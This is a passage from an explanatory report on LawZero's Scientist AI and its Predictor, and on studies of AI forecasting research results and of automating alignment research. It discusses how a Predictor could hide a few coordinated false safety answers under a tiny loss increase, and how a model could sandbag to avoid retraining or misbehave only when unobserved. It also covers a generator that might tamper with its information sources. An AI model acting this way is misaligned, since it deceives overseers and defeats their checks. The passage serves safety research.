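The penalty for inaccuracy may not prevent it either. Suppose training covers 10¹² safety questions equally, and a Predictor answers all of them perfectly except for the 10,000 it needs to get wrong. On each of those, it puts the probability of a harm at 0.1% when the true probability is 50%. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, each false answer adds about 2.8 to the expected loss on its question, but only one answer in 100 million is false, so the average loss rises by about 0.00000003. Developers would not notice such a small increase. Bengio and colleagues require that safety questions make up some minimum share of training, which would stop a Predictor from neglecting safety questions as a whole but would do little to prevent a few well-hidden false answers.

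The Predictor's lack of memory between questions also makes coordination harder, but only to a limited extent. Every copy of a trained Predictor contains the same learned rules, so copies could act together without communicating. If the scaffold includes a record of earlier questions in the context, a copy could also work out how far a plan had progressed.

### Beliefs the model cannot put into words

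A network may contain information that its answers don't reflect. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to honestly report what it believes, including facts that its developers have no other way to learn. Rewarding honesty directly is difficult because the person giving the reward often can't tell whether an answer is true, and may end up rewarding answers that only look true.

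Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, describes Scientist AI as Bengio's way of addressing this problem. In Wiblin's summary, current language models may represent the truth internally, but they answer questions as some persona would.

The proposed solution relies on answers that come with explanations, because the Explainer has to put its intermediate statements into words. According to Bengio and colleagues, an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion will make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. They expect that if a hidden goal were influencing the answers, some explanations would contain signs of it that people could find.

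Suppose an agent proposes a software update, and the Predictor gives it a 1% chance of causing a serious security breach. When asked, the Predictor also gives a 20% chance that the update contains a hidden user account, and a 50% chance of a breach if it does. These answers contradict each other, because the possibility of a hidden account alone makes the chance of a breach at least 10% (0.2 × 0.5). But the contradiction becomes visible only if somebody thinks of hidden accounts or the Explainer proposes them.

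It would be worse if part of the network had detected the hidden account but the Predictor could not express this in its answers. The Predictor might then give the account a probability of 0.1%, and no amount of questioning would reveal the problem, because its answers would be consistent with each other and omit what the network had detected.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved this problem. Internal representations could contain beliefs that can't be put into words, and an internal optimiser could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that their theorem doesn't require a full solution, because the steering would still need many coordinated errors. This protection again depends on R_shell and C_bad, which nobody can calculate.

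Answers from a single pass through the network have no explanation to check. A scaffold that used them to save time would lose whatever protection the explanations offer.

### How researchers could test the premises

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could disprove their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them into narrow bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. If they found many dangerous Predictors in one band, the claim would be false. Bengio and colleagues also suggest methods from statistical physics for exploring bands that ordinary sampling doesn't reach.

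Such a search can refute the claim but can't confirm it. If researchers examined 3,000 independently trained Predictors and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. To be equally confident that it was below one in a million, they would need about three million training runs. They might also miss a Predictor that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

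Another proposed test examines whether training might favour some Predictors over others with equal loss. Researchers would choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous set among these Predictors and check whether they can identify its members from the quantities that guide training. These include the gradients, which indicate how each adjustment would change the loss. If they could do so easily, training could accidentally favour such Predictors, and C_bad might be large.

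This second test looks more practical because it could start with small models. For example, researchers could define the stand-in as the Predictors that underestimate one invented hazard in a simulated world, then compare thousands of cheap training runs. The results might not carry over to large models, where internal optimisers seem more likely, but they would be the first measurements of a quantity that the whole argument depends on. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adding random noise during training to dilute any accidental bias, and say this needs theoretical and experimental work.

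### Criticism of the approach as a whole

Most published criticism concerns the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which predates the theorem. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an informal online critique, raises two objections that still apply to the new design.

Developers would have difficulty training the system without human text, but human text brings back the risk that the model will play a malicious character. Contextualization is meant to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues also consider the danger that the Predictor might explain its data by supposing that a hidden malicious agent produced them. They argue that people could discover this theory by asking the Predictor to explain the data. If an honest Predictor accepted the theory, its estimates of harm would also rise to account for the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. A dishonest Predictor, however,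 could accept the theory and leave it out of those estimates.

The critique also argues that a system can't discover causes without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A higher recovery rate among people who take a drug doesn't show that the drug works, since healthier people may be more likely to take it. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The critique's author answered that knowing causes come first would not solve much.

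The Predictor can learn from actions that other people take, which weakens the objection. If doctors assign a drug at random and publish the results, the Predictor can learn from their trial without running one. New questions are harder because nobody may have run the relevant experiment. This matters for the safety argument because a Predictor with wrong causal beliefs might badly misjudge the effects of releasing an answer. The theorem would not classify that Predictor as dangerous if the posterior contained the same mistake.

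### Risks outside the theorem

The theorem addresses one risk, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors together bring about H. Bengio and colleagues exclude several others:

- **Misuse.** Someone could deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm.
- **Honest error.** A Predictor could cause harm through uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computation.
- **Agents built on top.** The script that repairs software by querying the Predictor is one example.
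- **Several Predictors.** The result covers only a single Predictor.
- **Manipulated inputs.** Attackers could corrupt the training data or craft questions to produce false answers. Whoever chose the prior or the data could also design them so that even the correct posterior led to harm.

In a busy laboratory, it would be hard to keep Predictors from interacting. One team might use a Predictor to rate research ideas while another used a second Predictor to check the resulting code. If both had been trained on similar data, they could miss the same problems, and the second would not be an independent check on the first.

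The exclusion of agents may matter soonest. According to its press release, LawZero is now researching how to extend the system to agents, and any resulting product would need its own safety argument.

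## Assessing hypotheses in alignment research

LawZero expects alignment researchers to use its honest Predictor, if it succeeds in building one, to generate hypotheses and judge how probable they are. This could help them decide which ideas are worth testing experimentally.

### Questions for a Predictor

The Predictor accepts only statements that are true or false, so researchers would have to phrase their questions that way. They might ask how probable each of these is:

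- This model failed the test because it was hiding its abilities.
- A model trained with this method will stay honest on tasks unlike those in its training.
- If another team repeats this experiment, the effect will be at least half as large.

Ambiguous wording makes the probability of a hypothesis hard to interpret. "This model is deceptive" could mean that the model has produced a false answer, that it often does so, or that it is following a plan that depends on false answers. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to stay uncertain between possible readings of a statement instead of confidently picking the wrong one. A probability of 30% might therefore be a mixture of three quite different answers. A narrower statement, such as one about how many of 50 questions the model will get right, is easier to interpret and can be checked later.

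Researchers also have to decide which experiment to run next. A scaffold can work out an answer from several probabilities, even though the question isn't true-or-false. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that designing experiments from predictions could replace reinforcement-learning agents in science.

### Choosing an experiment

Suppose a model answers questions about computer hacking well, but does badly when the prompt mentions that developers will retrain any model with a high score. It may be failing on purpose to avoid retraining, which would be strategic deception. Or the extra sentence may confuse it, which would make the behaviour an artefact of the prompt. The Predictor assigns a probability of 0.2 to deception and 0.8 to the artefact.

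The researcher has time for one of two experiments. In experiment A, she puts the same threat in different words elsewhere in the prompt, and counts the result as positive if the model still does badly. In experiment B, she asks the model why it failed, and counts an evasive answer as positive. The Predictor estimates the probability of a positive result under each explanation:

| Experiment | If deception | If artefact |
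|---|---|---|
| A: reword the threat | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B: ask the model why | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The overall chance of a positive result in A is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

By Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise the probability of deception to 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43. A negative result would lower it to 0.02 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.03. Experiment B would change the probability much less, to about 0.23 after a positive result and 0.17 after a negative one.

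To compare experiments in general, researchers can measure uncertainty in bits. If one of two explanations has probability *p* and the other 1 − *p*, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when the two are equally likely, as with a fair coin, and 0 when one of them is certain. Here it starts at H(0.2), or about 0.722 bits. The expected information from an experiment is the starting uncertainty minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

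A: 0.722 − (0.42 × 0.985 + 0.58 × 0.216) ≈ 0.18 bits

B: 0.722 − (0.52 × 0.779 + 0.48 × 0.650) ≈ 0.005 bits

She should run A. A positive result would leave her less certain, since 0.43 is closer to 0.5 than 0.2 is. But a negative result is more likely and would almost rule out deception.

The choice can also depend on how long A and B take. Repeated runs of B can't yield more than 0.005 bits each on average, so she would need at least 40 of them to match A. If B took a minute and A took a month, she might reasonably begin with B. Her choice also depends on what she would do with the result. If her company would delay the model's release whenever the probability of deception was above 0.4, A could change that decision, but a single run of B could not.

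The recommendation depends on the accuracy of the Predictor's estimates. If confused models also did badly on the reworded prompt 80% of the time, rather than 30%, A would yield only about 0.009 bits. The calculation also assumes that one of the two explanations is right. Safety training may instead have taught the model to refuse questions about hacking whenever a prompt mentions developers. If the researcher doesn't think of this explanation and the Explainer doesn't generate it, she may interpret a positive result in A as evidence of deception.

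### Predicting the results of AI research

No trained Predictor is available to test, so the existing evidence comes from ordinary language models, some of which were further trained on past results. None of them was trained on contextualized data or trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The studies therefore show how well today's models predict research results, and are only indirect evidence of how well a Scientist AI might do.

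In an early neuroscience study, Luo and colleagues gave language models two versions of a published abstract, the original and one in which a language model had changed the results, and asked which was real. The models surpassed human experts, which seemed very encouraging. But Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, considered the task too easy, since even a small model scored above 80% after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A model might also identify the altered abstract because it reads oddly, which requires no knowledge of the experiment.

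Wen and colleagues set a harder task that was closer to a researcher's choice between two projects. They took pairs of methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways to get a chatbot to break its rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. The system had to predict which method would do better on more of the benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea newer than the model's training data.

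OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about 52% right. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool that looked up related papers, it got 77%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the methods, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random independently each time would score 25% under this rule, so 52% is a little better than it looks.

Papers usually report that their own new method won, so a system could score well simply by picking the newer idea. The researchers tested for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. The system was somewhat less accurate when the simpler or less specialized method had won.

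They also recruited 25 experts and gave them 45 pairs from five topics, including alignment. The majority answer of five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs and the system was right for 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs. With such a small sample, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. No topic had more than 12 pairs, so this comparison is very weak evidence about alignment in particular.

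A final test used unpublished ideas. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one, so a good prediction could save a lot of time. The system got 63.6% of 33 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

Small models can also learn this skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. After fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the better idea in 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without such training. The main test was easier in one respect than the one by Wen and colleagues, because its ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so the model didn't have to predict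 the results of later research. Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to newer results from other fields and to an independent set of pairs.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five recent models to predict the score that each proposed change to a program would produce, because choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. The researchers generated 288 ideas for eight small machine-learning tasks, half meant to improve the program and half meant to make it worse in a plausible way. They then ran the ideas and could analyse 269 of them.

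Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the idea that a system ranks highest will on average achieve √R² of the best idea's advantage over an average one. Here that is √0.49, or 70%, which would considerably help anyone who can test only one idea in ten.

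The errors could still be large. One idea was to make the first stage of a program that recognises dog breeds fit its data much less closely. Opus 5.5 predicted a substantial fall in the score, but the score rose by almost as much. Accuracy also varied between tasks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. All five models underestimated the size of large changes. Bansal and colleagues note that language models overestimate effects in social science experiments. A correction that works in one field could therefore make predictions worse in another.

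Each of these ideas took at most 15 minutes to run, and the researchers ran it only once, so some apparent errors may be random variation in the outcome. Predictions would be much more useful for training runs that take weeks. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether 11 language models could predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Such predictions could help researchers stop unpromising runs early. On fine-tuning runs, the best models had a skill score of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a program that extends the curve. On reinforcement-learning runs, the commercial models scored from −0.15 to 0.43, and the lowest score came from one of the two models that had best predicted the fine-tuning runs.

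A specialized predictor trained on past runs in the same study scored 0.79 when its training had included other runs from the same series of experiments, but only 0.28 when it had included none. A Predictor might likewise do well on familiar research but fail when a laboratory tries something new.

### Predicting misalignment

A study of emergent misalignment is more relevant to alignment researchers, who rarely want to predict better benchmark scores. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on data with one narrow flaw makes a model misbehave in many other ways. For instance, a model that has learned to flatter users about their business plans might also start to deceive them about other things.

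Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked whether AI can predict if fine-tuning will make a model misaligned by reading the data before training. Developers could then correct the data without creating the misaligned model. Their benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including flattery and reward hacking. To find the correct answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, each with one misaligned option. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose that option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would explain.

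The researchers scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which a failure emerged than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a probability. Models that forecast the effect of fine-tuning on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

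A system that split the problem into parts reached 0.801. An AI auditor first searched the dataset for harmful patterns. A language model then rated how strongly the data pushed towards the failure in question, and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the failure was in other training runs and how often the model already chose the misaligned option. The rating for general misbehaviour mattered most.

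The test also gives some evidence about predicting the behavior of stronger models from experience with weaker ones, a central problem in alignment. Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets that were also not used in the fitting. However, these five included GPT-4.1 and a model with 9 billion parameters, both far less capable than today's best models. Success across this gap in capability doesn't show that the method would work for a model that is better than people at most kinds of research.

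Good ranking also doesn't guarantee good probabilities. The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The system scored 0.134. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew this rate and always answered 22% would score

0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17.

GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, ranked cases almost as well as the formula did (0.785) when it was given the same four pieces of information and left to combine them itself. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%. A researcher could still use its rankings to decide which datasets to inspect first, but couldn't safely use its probabilities in a guardrail, which depends on rules such as "don't train if the risk is above 5%".

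These forecasts may not apply to behaviour outside a multiple-choice test. Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset. Models trained on the rest usually gave fewer misaligned answers, but a test in longer simulated conversations showed no clear benefit. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, not reinforcement learning, which Bengio blames for much of the misbehaviour in current agents.

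Patterns in a model's internal activity can also predict whether fine-tuning will lead to emergent misalignment, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A Predictor could use these patterns if someone measured them and added the measurements to its context as factual observations. Outside researchers usually can't take these measurements on commercial models, because companies keep the networks private.

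### Whether reasoning helps

LawZero expects the Predictor's explained answers to be more reliable than its quick ones on difficult questions. Results from existing models are mixed. In three studies, models that learned to write out their reasoning before answering did worse than models that learned to give only the answer. Wen and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 48% with reasoning and 77% without, while Mule and colleagues found a smaller gap, 71% with reasoning and 77% without. Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.542 with reasoning and 0.682 without.

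Letting an existing model reason for longer can help. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, although two weaker models hardly improved.

These results don't test LawZero's method. In two of the three training experiments, the model learned from its own reasoning, which the researchers kept whenever it led to an acceptable answer. Bad reasoning can lead to the right choice between two options half the time, so the models may have learned bad habits. Scientist AI's training would also penalise inconsistent reasoning. LawZero could test fairly early whether that is enough to make reasoning useful for research predictions, because the answers to past experiments already exist.

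### Knowing which predictions to trust

A researcher can use a fairly inaccurate forecaster if she knows when it is likely to be right. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that people and language models differ sharply in this respect. They wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%.

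The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time for the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time for those they rated most predictable. The models gave the same kind of rating, but their accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of the rating. An expert could therefore pick out some predictions worth acting on, while the best model could not, despite its slightly higher overall score. Newer models may do better, since those tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have since had several successors.

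Training can improve calibration, at least when answers are available. In the misalignment study, stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of about 5 percentage points for the system with the trained formula and 11 to 12 points for leading models without it. Scientist AI's designers have the much more ambitious goal of achieving similar calibration on every kind of question.

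Forecasters also need current information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on 287 questions about real events, using prices on the prediction market Polymarket for comparison. The models had to make each forecast as of 1 July 2026. Without a search tool, the best of the models released after that date scored 55.0 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Two of the models tested had special training to give calibrated probabilities, so developers are already pursuing this aim by routes other than LawZero's.

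A Predictor with a fixed dataset would have the same problem in a fast-moving field like alignment, so its scaffold would have to supply recent papers. The choice of material also affects accuracy. In a test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning correctly predicted 42% of a sample of AI research results without any papers, 53% with summaries of whole papers, and 39% with abstracts. Sehwag and colleagues found that background knowledge chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while background the models wrote themselves often lowered it.

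### Questions that nobody can check

In all these studies, the researchers could score the forecasts because they knew what had happened. Many important questions in alignment can't be scored this way yet. Nobody can check today whether an AI system built in 2030 will resist correction, and by the time anyone can, it may be too late to use the answer. Claims about an AI system's hidden intentions are even harder to check, because people may never be able to observe those intentions directly.

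Bengio and colleagues accept that intentions, thoughts and beliefs are unobservable, and that people can generally only infer their probabilities. However, they argue that these probabilities have definite values. Once the designers fix the prior and the dataset, Bayes' rule gives one posterior for each statement. The claim "given these data, the probability that this model intends to deceive us is below 10%" is therefore mathematically true or false, even if nobody can ever discover what the model intends.

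This gives training a definite target on questions where human raters would have to guess. If the designers knew that the Predictor was within three percentage points of the posterior, they could conclude from an answer of 20% that the posterior was between 17% and 23%. They would still not know whether the model was deceptive, or even whether 20% was a helpful estimate.

A correct posterior is uninformative when the available data fit both explanations equally well. Return to the model that may be hiding its hacking skills, and suppose that a deceptive model and an honest one would behave identically in every test so far. Each result then multiplies the odds by 1. After *n* tests, the odds of deception are

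(0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 1ⁿ = 0.25,

which is still a probability of 0.2, even after a million tests. A model that misbehaved only when it could tell that nobody was testing it would produce exactly this pattern. The Predictor would have calculated the posterior perfectly, but the researcher would have learned nothing from the tests.

Even a small difference in behaviour would help distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one. If a deceptive model revealed its deception in 1% of tests and an honest one never appeared deceptive, 100 tests without an incident would lower the probability of deception to about 8%, and 500 would lower it to about 0.2%. The number of tests matters much less than whether the two explanations predict different results.

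When the data are thin, the answer also depends heavily on the prior, which favours explanations with short descriptions. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose another equally reasonable language made the deception explanation three bits longer. The odds of deception would be eight times lower, and its probability would fall from 20% to 3%. The two priors would lead to nearly the same answer if there were plenty of informative data. When there isn't, each prior still gives a correct posterior, but a company might release the model based on one and delay it based on the other.

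Checking the Predictor on questions that do have answers doesn't fully solve this problem. In the earlier example, the Predictor forecast a 42% chance of a positive result in experiment A, and researchers could check many forecasts of that kind. But another Predictor might give deception a prior of 0.6 and the experiment a 0.5 chance of a positive result under deception. It would make the same forecast:

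0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42.

After a positive result, the first Predictor would assign deception a probability of 0.43 and the second 0.71. Their records on this experiment would be identical however often researchers repeated it with similar models. Researchers could find out which Predictor was better only by running an experiment whose result the two forecast differently.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a Predictor may be overconfident on rare questions, much as well-established scientific theories have failed when experiments reached untested conditions. An AI system more capable than any in the training data would present such a condition.

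Researchers can narrow the gap by creating cases in which they know the answer. They could train some models to hide a skill, mix them with ordinary models, and ask the Predictor to identify the ones hiding something. This would directly test how well it detects hidden behaviour, though only for the kinds of deception that people know how to create. Developers could also train a Predictor on records up to a certain date and compare its forecasts with later research. That would show how well it predicts a year or two ahead, and might also show whether its accuracy falls as models become more capable.

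A Predictor could be useful even when it can't answer the main question. If the scaffold calculates that every experiment a laboratory could run has an expected information gain close to zero, the researchers learn that more tests of the same kind would be a waste of time. They would need a new way to tell the explanations apart, such as a method for examining the model's internal activity.

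## Research steps that need action, and who would take them

Besides judging how probable a hypothesis is, a research project requires someone to think of the hypothesis, write code, run experiments and make sense of unexpected results. In the essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines AI systems that automate the whole process, from generating and criticizing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. He considers this the most important way AI could contribute to its own safety. The Predictor could do some of this work by answering questions, but the rest requires searching for new ideas or having someone take action.

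### The steps of a project

Suppose a researcher wants a chatbot to flatter its users less. The table divides her project into seven steps. "Search" means looking for something good among possibilities that nobody has listed, and "action" means changing something in the world, such as files on a computer or the money left in a research budget.

| Step | In the flattery project | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
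| Choosing a question | Deciding to study flattery in long conversations | Prediction, search and a view of what matters |
| Proposing ideas | Thinking of ways to train the model not to flatter | Search |
| Designing the experiment | Picking the model, the data and the test | Prediction if someone has listed the options, otherwise search |
| Writing code | Writing programs that train and test the model | Search and action |
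| Running it | Starting the training, fixing crashes, paying for computing time | Action |
| Interpreting results | Explaining why flattery fell in one test and rose in another | Prediction, and search if no known explanation fits |
| Deciding what to believe | Judging whether the method would work on other models | Prediction |

The Predictor is best suited to the final step. It could also do much of the experimental design once someone had listed the options. It could help a researcher choose a question by estimating how likely a study is to succeed, but it has no preferences, so it can't decide that studying flattery matters more than studying privacy.

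Writing code is harder to classify. A program is only text until someone runs it, but programmers rarely write a long program correctly the first time. They run it, read the error message and try again. The Predictor could estimate the probability that a given line contains a mistake, but a person or another system would have to write the line and test it.

### What agents can already do

Two studies from 2026 gave research projects to agents that ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

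In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks can measure, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. For each one, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, write the code and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code.

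The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, shares of 40% and 10% would give √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. If either benchmark showed no improvement, the score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

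For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also chose seven of these problems and asked 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their failures while the people could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind.

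In a more realistic test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations testing for the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is impressive, but the test covered only those ten kinds, and two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, which makes both models.

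Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a central question from each of two unpublished papers. Neither question had a ready-made score. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original papers' authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded it.

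They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was much better. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

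The agents gave up on good ideas too early. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried several signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

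Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same faults, although this agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders had also argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Companies have since released stronger models, so agents may already do better.

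### Whether execution or judgment is scarcer

In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, people supplied much of the judgment in advance by deciding which misbehaviour mattered and choosing benchmarks that measured it. The agents then worked without human direction and succeeded largely by trying many methods. Their success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that alignment research mainly lacks people or machines to write code and run tests. The choice of tests made a large difference, since the results did not generalize when the researchers let agents improve a single benchmark. The researchers propose that people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

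Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite shortage. Their agents had more capacity for execution than they used, but lacked the judgment to tell a promising result from a weak one. The two findings are compatible. Execution by agents now costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their human researchers, so judgment is now scarcer than execution where no benchmark can replace it.

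Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could make automated research dangerous even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Agents could produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then release the system with false confidence, which is worse than knowing they had failed.

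Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), also treats evaluation as a main obstacle but is more hopeful. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks a great deal of this research could help people automate the rest safely. For example, researchers could run experiments to find which ways of supervising an AI catch planted errors, then use those methods to check conceptual arguments. This plan works only if methods that catch errors in checkable work also catch them in work where nobody knows the answer.

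An honest Predictor would supply judgment, which is now scarcer than execution partly because agents do so much of the execution. Under a ban on agents, people would have to write the code and run the experiments again, and this work could once more take up most of a project. The Predictor might therefore speed up research least under such a ban, which is the situation for which its supporters recommend it.

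It is also unclear how much the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would have gained from better judgment. AI reviewers had repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a new approach. A Predictor that gave the draft a 2% chance of acceptance might have made the problem harder to miss, especially since the AI reviewers usually called hopeless papers "weak" rejects. It might also have separated the fatal flaws from the minor ones, which the reviewers tended to list together, but someone would still have had to think of a better experiment.

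### Whether discovery needs a goal

Critics of non-agentic AI think this last ability can't be separated from having goals. A hard problem has too many possible approaches to try at random. A successful researcher notices that an approach is failing, works out why, learns a technique that may help later and returns to the problem, sometimes over many years. She chooses each step for what it will lead to. On this view, a system that had learned to do the same would have learned to pursue goals, even if its designers called it non-agentic.

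The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed fit part of this argument. Their agents knew the literature and started with reasonable ideas, but did not change course well enough to reach the goal. However, developers had trained the underlying models to complete tasks, so training for goals was evidently not enough for discovery either.

LawZero responds by separating proposing from judging, as Bengio and colleagues do with the Explainer and the Predictor. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that this separation allows creative thought without compromising safety.

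How well this works depends on how often the generator proposes something good. Suppose the generator produces 10,000 ideas and one in 1,000 would work, so about ten are good. If the Predictor recognizes 90% of good ideas and wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones, it passes about nine good ideas and 100 bad ones. A laboratory that can test an idea in 30 minutes on one chip could test all 109 in under three days. If each test took a month, testing them all would take about nine years. If only one idea in a million would work, the list would probably contain no good ideas, and a more accurate Predictor would not help.

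A better generator needs training. Bengio and colleagues outlined one way to do this for experiments in 2025, without running any of them:

1. The system draws a possible experiment.
2. It draws a theory about the subject, choosing more probable theories more often.
3. It draws a result that the experiment might give if the theory were true.

It then scores the draw by how much more likely the result is under that theory than overall:

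log₂(P(result | theory) ÷ P(result)).

In the earlier experiment on a model that might be hiding its hacking skills, researchers reworded the threat of retraining. A positive result then had a 90% chance if the model was deceptive and a 42% chance overall, so a draw of "deceptive" and "positive" would score log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.42), or about 1.1 bits. Other draws score lower, some of them below zero, and the average over many draws is 0.18 bits, which is the expected information from the experiment. One neural network learns to estimate this average from a description of the experiment. Another learns to propose informative experiments more often than uninformative ones, without proposing only the best one.

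This generator learns from a score, which looks somewhat like learning to pursue a goal, but the score comes from calculations inside the computer and not from events in the world. The generator therefore isn't rewarded for influencing people, though it could still exploit mistakes in the calculation, for instance by proposing experiments whose value the Predictor overestimates. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with the sources of its information, and they would exclude experiments that involve such tampering from those it may consider.

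They also acknowledge that a generator can miss good theories entirely. They compare it to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. She can guess from the shape of the land she has already covered, but she can't be sure she has found every peak unless she visits every spot. Their partial remedy is to give the system all existing human theories, so that it at least considers those. This would help with judging old ideas, but alignment research may need new ones.

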